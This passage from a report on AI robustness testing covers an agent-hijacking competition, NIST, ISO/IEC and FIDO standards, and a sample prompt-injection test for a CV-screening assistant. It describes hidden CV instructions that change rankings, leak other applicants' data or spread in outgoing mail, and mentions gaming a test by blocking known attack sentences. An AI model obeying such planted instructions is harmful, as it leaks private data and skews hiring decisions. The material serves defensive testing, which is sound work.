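The competition used two kinds of judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its commands with a pattern. A language model read the agent's final answer and scored it from 0 to 10 on criteria that included whether the answer concealed the attack. An attack passed this judge only if every score exceeded 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model.

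Concealment is a sensible criterion when the user could still undo the damage. If an agent marks an important e-mail as read and tells the user, the user can still read it. Concealment would be the wrong criterion for leaks from the recruitment assistant, because nobody can recall another applicant's CV once it has left the company. If a test required concealment, an assistant that leaked the CV and then reported the leak would pass. The outgoing mail is enough to show whether the assistant leaked the CV.

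#### Reusing the attacks

Some attacks worked on many models and in many scenarios. CAISI points out that attacks that had succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester who collects attacks should therefore prioritize those that have worked on a robust model.

The organisers released the test environment and compiled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, which they run for others on request. They published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models (models whose developers do not release them for download). If the recruitment assistant runs on one of those closed models, it will probably resist all 95, so the provider will learn almost nothing from testing with them.

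Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios and models. It had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection. The recent rounds are a better guide to current models than the first round, but they still test models in the organisers' scenarios, without the provider's own tools and safeguards.

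### What NIST specifies for red teaming

NIST has published several documents that bear on such tests, but none of them prescribes a complete test for hijacking.

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement that organisations can use as a legal defence in Texas, consists largely of suggested actions. NIST suggests red teaming to assess resilience to prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and several other attacks. It also calls for adversarial testing "at a regular cadence" but gives no interval. NIST asks organisations to check that the people who run these exercises did not help develop the model being tested, and to record the instructions that red teamers receive.

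An appendix to the NIST profile describes four types of red team: members of the public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. It does not specify how large a team should be, how long it should work or what it should measure. NIST also warns that results from laboratory tests may not carry over to real use. The profile is at level 2 on the four-level scale, though it is voluntary.

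*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines AI 800-1, recommends using a red team to attack a model's safeguards (Practice 4.2). The developer should give the team a clearly defined task and a measure of success, and compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or an easier task. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.

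This advice helps red teams make up for often having less time than real attackers. Suppose two employees spend three days attacking the recruitment assistant and fail. Someone who sells hijacking services might spend three months. The provider cannot pay for three months of testing, but it can show its testers the hidden instructions and the list of tools, which would save them much of the work of discovering them.

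The draft also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. The developer then records the goal, the team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time, and a summary of the results. Much of this describes how to run a test, so the draft is at level 2 with elements of level 3, though it sets no pass mark.

The draft's main limitation is its scope. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it to help developers of large models deal with users who deliberately misuse them to endanger public safety, for example by building weapons. An applicant who hijacks the assistant is an outsider rather than a user, and a recruiter who asks it to screen out older applicants is not endangering public safety. A provider can use the draft's method for both cases but cannot claim that the draft covers them. The text also remains a draft. NIST was still citing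 the second draft, from January 2025, a year later.

### Benchmarks and statistics

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program runs and scores. The draft describes practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. CAISI does not appear to have published a final version.

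NIST's draft focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to robustness, according to a passage quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A fixed benchmark, like the old attacks in AgentDojo, is useful for comparing two versions of the recruitment assistant because the attacks stay the same, but it will miss weaknesses that only a new attack would exploit.

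The Princeton researchers criticise the draft for presenting the number of trials per task mainly as a balance between cost and certainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times in their own research. They argue that two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. If one always fails on the same tasks, its developer can find and fix the cause, but the other may fail on different tasks each time.

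Suppose a tester plants a hidden instruction in 40 recruitment scenarios and runs each one ten times. The assistant tries to leak data in 40 of the 400 runs, or 10%. Those 40 attempts could all come from four scenarios that fail on every run, and the provider may discover that all four involve CVs in the same file format. Alternatively, every scenario could have a 10% chance of an attempt on each run. About 26 of the 40 scenarios would then produce at least one attempt in ten runs, and no single fix would be likely to help.

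NIST's final report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), provides a way to measure this difference. It uses a generalised linear mixed model to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning problems, but results for each problem were more consistent in one set, while results varied less between problems in the other.

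The report also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is less certain because its estimate depends on which questions the benchmark includes. In the example with four leaking scenarios, treating the 400 runs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. But repeating a scenario that always gives the same result adds no information about other scenarios. Counting the 40 scenarios instead of the runs gives an interval of about 4% to 23% for the wider population of similar scenarios.

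Keller and colleagues apply their methods to ordinary benchmarks, not to attacks. As with the X-ray classifier, even the wider interval does not account for the effect of a better attack.

Based on these descriptions, neither document reaches even level 1 for hijacking, because neither sets out the attack or requires a test for it. Once a tester has chosen an attack, the documents can still help them run it consistently and calculate the uncertainty.

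### Guidance on agents and red teaming that is still to come

In January 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to test agents. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) included questions about how to assess the security of a particular agent, and which documents from a model's developer would help the companies that build on it. The provider of the recruitment assistant needs answers to both. Comments closed on 9 March.

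CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to produce standards for agents. An unsigned web summary, *NIST AI 600-1*, dates a CAISI initiative on agents to February 2026 and describes it as the first sign that NIST will issue guidance on them. The initiative does not appear to have produced a test procedure, and the planned SP 800-53 overlay for agents has not been published, so neither has a place on the four-level scale yet.

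A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, leaves the design of the test to each organisation. NIST (2026) asked for comments on it in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for building an evaluation from several "events", called the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The method is meant to work for every kind of AI system, from simple models to agents, so it is unlikely to specify individual attacks, such as how to hijack an assistant that reads CVs.

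ISO and IEC are preparing a Technical Specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 and is still listed at that first stage, with no published draft. According to its scope, the document will give guidance on identifying risks and attack vectors, planning and carrying out red teaming, and reporting the findings. It will apply to all types of AI system and be "technology-agnostic", so it will probably describe the steps of an exercise without specifying how many attempts an attacker gets or what access they have.

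A companion project, Part 8, covers the quality of systems that turn written prompts into text. It builds on Part 7 and includes red teaming. ISO/IEC describes it as containing requirements as well as guidance, so an assessor might have more to check than under Part 7. A working group has prepared a draft.

Governments have also agreed on some testing practices, but not for red teaming. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explicitly excludes red-team testing, even when it is automated, so a provider cannot correctly cite it as a method for testing prompt injection. The guidance also excludes evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices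 apply to them, and refers readers elsewhere for details.

| Document | Status | What it offers a tester of agents | Level for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Final, voluntary | Calls for red teaming against prompt injection | 2 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, voluntary | Explains how to set up and record a red-team exercise, for misuse only | 2, partly 3 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Practices for running and reporting benchmarks | — |
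| NIST AI 800-3 | Final, voluntary | Statistical methods | — |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way | No test procedure so far | — |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Early project | Steps of a red-team exercise, judging by its scope | Probably 2, partly 3 |
| International network's guidance | Published, voluntary | Excludes red teaming | — |

### A minimal test for the recruitment assistant

The provider can combine the useful parts of these documents in its own test. The test below is small enough for a company with a few developers, and its figures are invented.

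The tester first builds a copy of the assistant that sends its e-mail to a closed test system, so that a successful attack harms nobody. The copy contains 60 vacancies with 20 fictitious applicants each. Every applicant's file and the provider's hidden instructions contain a unique reference number, so a program can identify what leaked if one of these numbers appears in an outgoing message.

For each of the five attacks on the assistant's list, the tester then writes down what counts as success.

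| Attack | Success for the attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction that changes the ranking | The applicant reaches the top five more often than with the same CV without the instruction | Program |
| Hidden instruction that sends out information | A message to an unauthorised recipient contains a reference number | Program |
| Hidden instruction that spreads | An outgoing message passes the instruction on | Program, then a person for reworded copies |
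| Misuse by a recruiter | Older applicants drop out of the shortlist although their CVs are otherwise identical | Program |
| Wording chosen to raise the ranking | The applicant reaches the top five more often than with a plainly worded CV that contains the same facts | Program, after a recruiter has compared the facts |

Three of the five need a comparison, because a single ranking does not show whether the attack made a difference. An average applicant would rank in the top five of 20 about 25% of the time without the attack. If the same applicant ranks in the top five in 45% of the runs with a hidden instruction, the attack has added 20 percentage points.

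Automated scoring can also be wrong. For example, the reference numbers will not reveal a leak if the assistant summarises an applicant's career in its own words. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Its document excludes red teaming, but the advice is still good here. A person could read 50 outgoing messages that the program passed as harmless and 50 that it flagged.

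Two testers who did not build the assistant get one week and 20 of the vacancies to develop their attacks. They know the hidden instructions and the available tools, and can make unlimited attempts. An applicant would have far less knowledge and far fewer attempts, but these advantages partly make up for the testers' short time and small team. They start with published attacks that have beaten robust models and adapt them to the assistant.

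At the end of the week, the testers choose their strongest attack for each of the five goals and stop changing it. They run each attack on the remaining 40 vacancies, ten times per vacancy with the provider's controls on and ten times with them off, for a total of 4,000 runs. Another 800 runs without any attack provide a comparison for the rankings and show whether the controls interfere with ordinary work. The check on ordinary work is needed because an assistant could resist every hidden instruction by refusing to open any CV.

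If 4,800 runs are too many, the tester should cut runs per vacancy before cutting vacancies. Five runs per vacancy are still enough to distinguish an attack that always works on a few vacancies from one that sometimes works on many. Testing fewer vacancies would make the result less certain for vacancies outside the test.

For each attack, the tester reports the average success rate and the share of vacancies in which the attack succeeded at least once in ten runs. Ranking attacks need a comparison, so their second figure is the share of vacancies in which the applicant reached the top five clearly more often than without the attack. The average better reflects the risk from an applicant who tries once, while the second figure better reflects the risk from someone who can keep trying.

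If no data leaks from any of the 40 vacancies when the controls are on, testers can be 95% confident that this attack would leak data in fewer than about 7% of similar vacancies over ten runs. The controls may work, or the testers may just not have been very good.

The runs with the controls off help to tell these explanations apart. If the attack often makes the unprotected assistant send out CVs, the attack works and the controls have stopped it. If the attack also fails without the controls, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. The provider can then give the testers an older model that others have already hijacked. If they cannot hijack that model, they need more time or the provider needs different testers.

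## Set a pass mark, and decide how much a standard should prescribe

Before the first test, a provider has to decide which result would stop it from releasing the system. The standards leave both this pass mark and the choice of attack to the provider, and the choice of attack largely determines what the pass mark means.

### Two providers, two tests

Suppose two providers, A and B, sell similar X-ray classifiers. Provider A tests its classifier with a single step of the fast gradient sign method and a perturbation budget of 1/255. It argues that clinics are unlikely to carry out a stronger attack, and sets a pass mark of 85% robust accuracy. Provider B uses the four attacks in AutoAttack, adapted to two classes, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and sets a pass mark of 55%. The table gives invented results, including the score each classifier would get on the other provider's test.

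| Test | A's classifier | B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 91% |
| A's test: one step, 1/255 | 91% | 88% |
| B's test: AutoAttack, 4/255 | 12% | 58% |

Provider A reports 91%, provider B reports 58%, and both have passed.

Both can also satisfy the texts. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lists the fast gradient sign method as a possible attack. It also requires providers to choose and justify their thresholds in advance, and both did. Clause 11.9 of prEN 18282, on acceptance criteria, is too short to include limits for individual products, and the quality metrics in NIST's outline of controls are "organization-defined".

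An insurer that compared 91% with 58% would probably buy the weaker classifier. It also could not convert one test's score into the other's, because the gap between them varies by classifier. A's score falls by 79 percentage points between the two tests, and B's falls by 30.

The arrangement also puts the more careful provider at a disadvantage. If B had set its pass mark at 60%, it would have had to withhold its classifier while A went on selling its own.

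Better reporting would solve part of this without any pass mark. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a toolkit that attacks image models, recommends reporting how performance changes with attack effort, such as the perturbation size or the number of queries. If both providers ran the same attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and published all four scores, the insurer could compare the classifiers at whichever perturbation size it considered realistic.

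### How testers measure fake fingerprints and faces

Makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems have had an international standard for adversarial tests since 2017. The tests cover physical attacks, such as holding a gelatine copy of someone's fingerprint against a sensor or their photograph in front of a camera. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), or ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to test products against these "presentation attacks" and report the results.

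Each fake is a presentation attack instrument, and instruments made by the same method form a species. Gelatine fingerprints made to two different recipes are two species. The English text in *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), from a Czech standards database, defines an error rate for each side of the problem:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one species that the detector takes for genuine.
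- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the detector takes for fakes.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) applies to the complete system, including the comparison with the stored fingerprint or face. It is the share of impostors' attempts with one species that end in acceptance.

Testers calculate the attack rates separately for each species because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives an example of two systems tested on ten species. The first detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each species. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. The standard therefore recommends using the highest APCER among the species that an attacker of a given strength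 could make, which would be 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

A system can also resist fakes by rejecting almost everyone. In one of the standard's illustrations, one setting accepts no fakes but turns away 65% of genuine users, while another accepts 41% of fakes and turns away 1% of genuine users. Evaluators of complete systems have to report the sum of the two rates, which is 65% for the first setting and 42% for the second. In the standard's second illustration, a well-chosen setting brings the rates to 3% and 4%, for a total of 7%. The X-ray classifier needs a similar check, because a classifier that never reported a tumour would defeat every fraudulent clinic but also miss every real tumour.

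The test report has to describe how the testers made the fakes, how much skill and effort this took, how many people took part, and what the evaluator knew about the product's defences. Reports with these details would have exposed the difference between providers A and B at once.

But ISO/IEC 30107-3 contains no compulsory list of species and no pass mark. It prescribes how to measure and report, which is most of level 3 on the four-level scale, and leaves the choice of attacks to the evaluator. ISO/IEC explains that a complete list is impossible because thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratios all affect a fake fingerprint, so current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would still not apply to the next new material.

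### The limits that FIDO adds

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways to sign in without passwords, runs certification programmes that use the ISO/IEC metrics and add limits. The figures here come from version 4.1 of the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025), dated 6 January 2025.

An accredited laboratory chooses 14 species, six from an easier group (Level A) and eight from a harder one (Level B). It makes one fake of each species for each of 15 test subjects and tries each fake ten times. That makes 210 fakes and 2,100 attempts, or 150 attempts per species.

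| Certification | Limit for each species | Limit across all species | Limit on rejecting genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None | 7% or 5%, depending on level |
| Biometric component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None | 7% or 5%, depending on level |
| Face verification for remote identity checks | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) | 7% or 5%, depending on level and type of reference image |

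This is level 4. For face verification, the overall limit is stricter than the per-species limit. A product that accepted ten fakes of every species would meet the per-species limit but fail the overall one, because it would have accepted 140 fakes in total.

Even with 150 attempts, chance has a large effect on the result. A product that accepts ten fakes of a species passes with a measured rate of 7%, although the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 4% to 12%. Products can also fail by bad luck. If fakes of every species succeeded 4% of the time, independently of each other, a product would pass on any one species about 96% of the time but on all 14 only about 57%. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

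Before using a fake to test a product, FIDO's laboratories have to confirm that the fake works, for example by presenting it to a similar system with no fake detection. Otherwise, a badly made gelatine finger would make any sensor look secure. Running the attacks on the recruitment assistant with its controls switched off likewise checks that the attacks work.

The tests concentrate on attacks that need little expertise, so a certificate does not show that a product can resist a specialist. In slides for the FIDO Alliance, Schuckers (2025) says that detecting presentation attacks is still an unsolved problem, though the algorithms are improving.

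### Fix the attacker's strength instead of the attack

Under the Common Criteria, the established framework for evaluating the security of IT products, an evaluation instead specifies how strong an attacker the product must resist. The evaluator can try anything within that attacker's reach. The framework's methodology for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), explicitly places no constraints on the method of attack.

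Evaluators measure the strength of an attack, its "attack potential", by awarding points for five factors. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists the ranges:

| Factor | Highest score | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 19 | More than six months |
| Expertise | 8 | Experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | Secrets that only a few people know |
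| Window of opportunity | 10 | Access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 9 | Several kinds of custom-made equipment |

The total places the attack in a band that corresponds to an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High potential. If a product has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers and the evaluator finds an attack that requires Moderate potential, the product can still pass, and the evaluator records the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

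Two attacks on the X-ray classifier show how the scoring works. In the first, a clinic spends a month building a substitute from the same public network and then submits one altered image. The month adds 4 points and easy access adds 1. In the second, the clinic has no substitute and submits 160 altered images over eight weeks to learn from the answers. This adds 7 points for time and 10 for access, because the attack needs access for more than a month. If both attacks need the same expertise, equipment and knowledge, the first scores 12 points fewer, which makes it the easier attack. The provider should therefore worry more about the substitute, and limiting the number of images each clinic may submit would not help much. For knowledge, Common Criteria give between zero and three points when, as in this case, the developer has altered a public design.

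This approach would expose the flaw in provider A's claim that clinics could not manage an attack stronger than a single small step. An evaluator could answer that AutoAttack is free, runs on ordinary computers and needs little expertise, so even a weak attacker could use it.

However, the usual pass rule is too strict for most AI models. According to *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3*, one attack that works repeatedly is enough to fail a Common Criteria evaluation. A fingerprint sensor can detect nearly all the fakes in a standard set and still fail because the evaluator builds one "golden fake" that always gets through. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), Hughes, who is involved in that ISO project, says biometrics testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?" B's classifier mislabels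 42% of images under attack, so it would fail the yes-or-no test, as would A's.

The European project BEAT adapted the scoring to biometrics by adding the attack's success rate and the difficulty of obtaining the victim's fingerprint or face. AI evaluators could similarly state the attacker's strength and the success rate they will tolerate at that strength.

The points are only rough guides. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology. For smart cards, the EU's certification scheme uses separate guidance, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (current version 16 December 2025). Evaluators using it score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Separate scores would suit prompt injection, where a skilled attacker may need weeks to find a wording that works, but anyone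 can then paste it into a CV.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, objects that evaluators apply the smart-card method to products it was not designed for. The method concentrates on physical attacks, although remote attacks matter more for connected devices, and it hardly considers attacks with several parts. The slides also list AI agents as a new factor in how long it takes to find a vulnerability. If an agent can do in a day what used to take an expert two months, the same attack scores 7 points lower for time alone, and a product that passed last year may no longer resist the attackers named on its certificate.

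### NIST's process-based alternative

NIST is working on a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that would leave the choice of methods, attacks and limits to each organisation. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a "zero draft" of the standard, a preliminary text for a standards committee to develop. The standard would guide an organisation from its objectives to measurable requirements, and then to a choice of methods.

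For the X-ray classifier, the objective might be to prevent insurance fraud. The provider would turn this into a requirement, such as a maximum share of altered scans that lead to a payment, and then choose tests to check whether the system meets it. Starting from the objective can catch mistakes that a fixed attack procedure would miss. NIST gives the example of an organisation that defines the security of its system as the security of the model alone. Its tests would not assess the infrastructure, however good the attacks on the model were.

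NIST does not prescribe methods, mainly because the field is changing too quickly and AI systems vary too much in their components, surroundings and users. It also says that a narrower, more precisely defined measurement is easier to repeat but can reveal less about what the organisation wants to know. For example, two laboratories can closely reproduce robust accuracy at 4/255, but that measurement doesn't show how the system responds when a clinic submits another patient's X-ray.

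The approach does little to stop weak tests, though. Provider A could state an objective, derive a requirement, choose its one-step attack and document its reasons. The planned documentation would help a reader notice the problem, since it should cover what the evaluators could not measure, how far the results generalise and why they made their choices. But the reader would need to know enough about attacks to see that A's reasons were poor.

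Two American organisations have welcomed the project. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, endorsed NIST's aim of rigorous testing. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised a process that could produce voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise". Neither position rules out pass marks, which an industry can also set for itself, as FIDO's members did.

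The TEVV text has made little visible progress. Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 NIST's project page still had only the outline. By then, NIST had published the first full version of the companion draft, on documenting models and datasets. Once the TEVV draft is ready, NIST will submit it to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. That committee would have to propose it internationally, and the ISO/IEC subcommittee would have to accept it, so a finished standard is probably years away.

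### Should a standard prescribe the attacks?

FIDO's programme shows how prescription can save buyers work. Before it began, companies that bought biometric products had to investigate each vendor themselves, and vendors had to prove their performance again for each customer (SecureIDNews, *FIDO launches Biometric Component Certification Program to grade biometric products*, 2018). Now a buyer can ask for a product certified to BioLevel 2. ENISA's advisory group wants something similar for AI.

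Assessors also benefit, because they can check a limit of ten errors in 150 attempts by counting. To challenge provider A, they would have to argue with it about what clinics can do, and A knows its product better than assessors do. A prescribed minimum attack would settle that argument in advance and remove A's incentive to test lightly.

Biometrics shows why NIST's point about the speed of change is a serious objection. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, considers detection of presentation attacks "fairly mature", and Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* calls injection the industry's main fear in 2026. Yet under version 4.1 of FIDO's requirements, vendors of face verification only have to document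 their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents. A product could therefore pass all 2,100 attempts and still be easy to fool by injection.

Supporters of prescription can reply that committees revise lists. FIDO raised the number of harder species from six to eight in 2021 and added deepfake videos in 2023. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's head, says in Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* that the programme will keep changing with the threats. Other bodies have started to close the gap on injection attacks. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) provides a framework for evaluating defences, and ETSI 119 461, a standard on identity checks, already requires tests with documented evidence, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization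 developments*. The list did age, but a scheme that can issue a new version every year or two can update its list more easily than a European standard that has to go through a public enquiry.

Developers may also tune their products to the list. FIDO's laboratories have to give vendors the recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing", so a vendor could train its detector on exactly those materials and neglect the rest. Similarly, the provider of a recruitment assistant could pass a test based on a published set of 50 hidden instructions by blocking those 50 sentences, without making the assistant any harder to hijack with different wording.

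The harm from tuning a system to a test depends on the test. A developer who trains an image classifier to withstand every attack in a strong suite at 4/255 has probably made it more robust in general, because the suite searches for the worst change to each image. Blocking 50 test sentences in a language model achieves almost nothing. Prescribing a test is therefore less risky for image classifiers than for language models.

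The third objection is that systems differ too much for a common test. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (*FRAME*, 2025) criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on technical robustness while overlooking where a system runs, what it depends on and whether an attack is feasible there. They also note that earlier attempts to account for these factors worked only in particular domains.

One reply is to prescribe by type of product. FIDO can use one limit for all fingerprint sensors because they do the same job, even though their hardware differs. Chest X-ray classifiers also have a common task. It also helps to divide the work, as biometrics does. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the measurements for everyone, and a separate scheme sets limits for its own products and can change them without revising the standard. For AI, ISO/IEC 24029-3 could require common measurements and leave the budget and pass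 mark to a scheme for medical imaging. This would work less well for recruitment assistants because they vary more.

### A required minimum plus an adaptive part

Some evaluation schemes already combine a fixed list with attacks tailored to the product. FIDO requires laboratories to adapt four of the eight harder attack species to the product's technology, and its secretariat must approve the choice. In Common Criteria evaluations of biometric products, evaluators consider at least all the well-known attacks and then develop their own. Testing with only a fixed list can greatly understate how vulnerable a system is. In NIST's agent-hijacking study, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

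A clause for X-ray classifiers could read as follows, with invented figures:

> The provider shall attack 1,000 images with the attack suite named in the annex, at a budget of 4/255. An independent tester, who has the classifier's parameters and a description of its defences, shall then spend ten working days developing further attacks within the same budget. An image counts as robust only if every attack in both parts fails on it.

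Provider A's classifier would score at most 12%, whatever A believed about clinics. B's score might drop from 58% to 51% in the adaptive part. A much larger drop would suggest that B had tuned its defences to the suite. The committee could update the annex when better attacks appeared, and the adaptive part would give some protection in the meantime.

Results from the adaptive part are less comparable, because a skilled tester will find more in ten days than a poor one. The clause sets the tester's time and knowledge, as the Common Criteria do for attackers, but it cannot set the tester's skill. A scheme could check skill by having each laboratory first attack a reference classifier with known weaknesses, and reject laboratories that find few of them. Ten days of an expert's time may also be expensive for a small provider, so a scheme could reasonably ask for fewer days where an error would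 do less harm.

The clause still needs a pass mark, which the provider or committee should derive from the harm. Suppose the insurer expects 100 altered scans a year, pays 5,000 euros for each false tumour and can accept an annual loss of 25,000 euros. It can tolerate five successful attacks in 100, or 5%. Neither classifier comes close to that alone. B's classifier fails on 42% of images under attack, so the detector and the radiologists would have to catch nearly nine out of ten of those failures. The 5% limit should therefore apply to the whole system, with separate minimums for the classifier's robustness and its accuracy on ordinary scans.

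The limit also has to allow for chance. In a test with 500 altered scans, 25 successful frauds would be exactly 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the provider should accept no more than 16 successful frauds.

The test for the recruitment assistant already starts from published attacks and lets the testers adapt them, so it mainly needs pass marks. A leak of other applicants' CVs is serious enough to use the Common Criteria's yes-or-no rule, so one repeatable leak with the controls on should stop the release. A changed ranking does less damage each time and is harder to prevent completely, so the provider could set a limit instead, such as an increase of no more than two percentage points in an applicant's chance of reaching the top five, if it runs enough tests to detect a difference that small.

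## Record the test so that an assessor can judge it

An assessor may see only the written record of a test, so a provider that tested carefully may still be unable to prove it. Some rules require evidence that a test procedure exists, others require a description of the method, and the AI Act also requires the raw results.

### What the provider has to write down

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation for every high-risk system, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain. Under point 2(g), the provider must describe its testing procedures, test data and metrics, and include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that failed its first test and passed the second therefore has to include both reports.

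The annex does not specify what a log of attacks should contain, so a file with 400 lines reading "attack blocked" is a test log. An assessor cannot check from that file whether the test was scored correctly, but can do so from a log with the full text of every CV, every action the recruitment assistant took and every e-mail it sent.

Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system. If the provider of the X-ray classifier reported only overall accuracy under attack, it would have to justify leaving out the share of tumours the classifier still finds. Under point 7, a provider with no harmonised standard to apply must describe its own solutions in detail and list the other standards it used. For now, a provider that took its attacks from NIST's taxonomy or ISO/IEC 27090 would say so here.

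Smaller companies may provide all this on a simplified form, which the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to draw up (Council of the European Union (2026)). If the form has only a short box for test results, an assessor may have to ask for the logs separately.

Customers usually see only the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and customers can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. Because this is a summary, a provider could write "91% robust accuracy" and leave out the attack and the perturbation budget. A useful entry for the recruitment assistant would give the numbers of test vacancies and leaks, describe what the testers knew, and warn that connecting a new tool makes the result out of date. It should leave out the wording of the attacks, because an applicant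 could copy it.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, covers how the provider organises its testing. The details here come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment in October 2025, and may have changed before publication. Clause 8.4 requires test plans with methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must follow best practice and be reproducible, so the plan has to set out the test conditions. The provider must also keep written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any necessary action, but the clause does not mention raw logs.

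An assessor can cite the words "best practice" to object if a provider tests an image classifier with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, but the provider still chooses the limits.

The draft also requires test plans to suit the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A recruiter who uses the assistant to screen out older applicants is clearly misusing it. The provider should also test what happens when an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, because the draft lists cybersecurity among the system requirements that the provider has to verify. A provider that read the misuse clause literally might leave this attack out, since the applicant is arguably not using the assistant at all.

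ISO/IEC 42001 is less demanding. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4* page summarises the relevant control as documented procedures for verification and validation, with criteria for how and when to use them. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 AI system technical documentation* (2025) says the documentation should also cover test methods, acceptable error rates and change logs. NIST matches the standard's guidance on these procedures and on technical documentation to an outcome in its own AI Risk Management Framework, so one set of records can serve both the standard and the framework.

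An organisation can even leave out the verification control. Under ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023), it draws up a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. A company that develops AI would struggle to justify excluding verification. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European standard may not let providers choose from a list of controls in this way.

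Two drafts will add to these rules. Clause 12 of prEN 18282 covers the documentation of security tests, and NIST's AI 800-2 recommends ways to report benchmark results.

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, advises on what to keep. The supplier of the recruitment assistant's language model may withdraw the tested version long before the ten years are up. After that, the logs will be the only evidence, because nobody can repeat the test.

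### Who reads the record

The provider of the recruitment assistant is the first reader of its own test record. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that employment systems go through "internal control", without a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products before sale). The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the assistant complies. It can rerun any test but has little reason to look for faults, so it should have someone who did not run the test review the record.

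The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to employment systems. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

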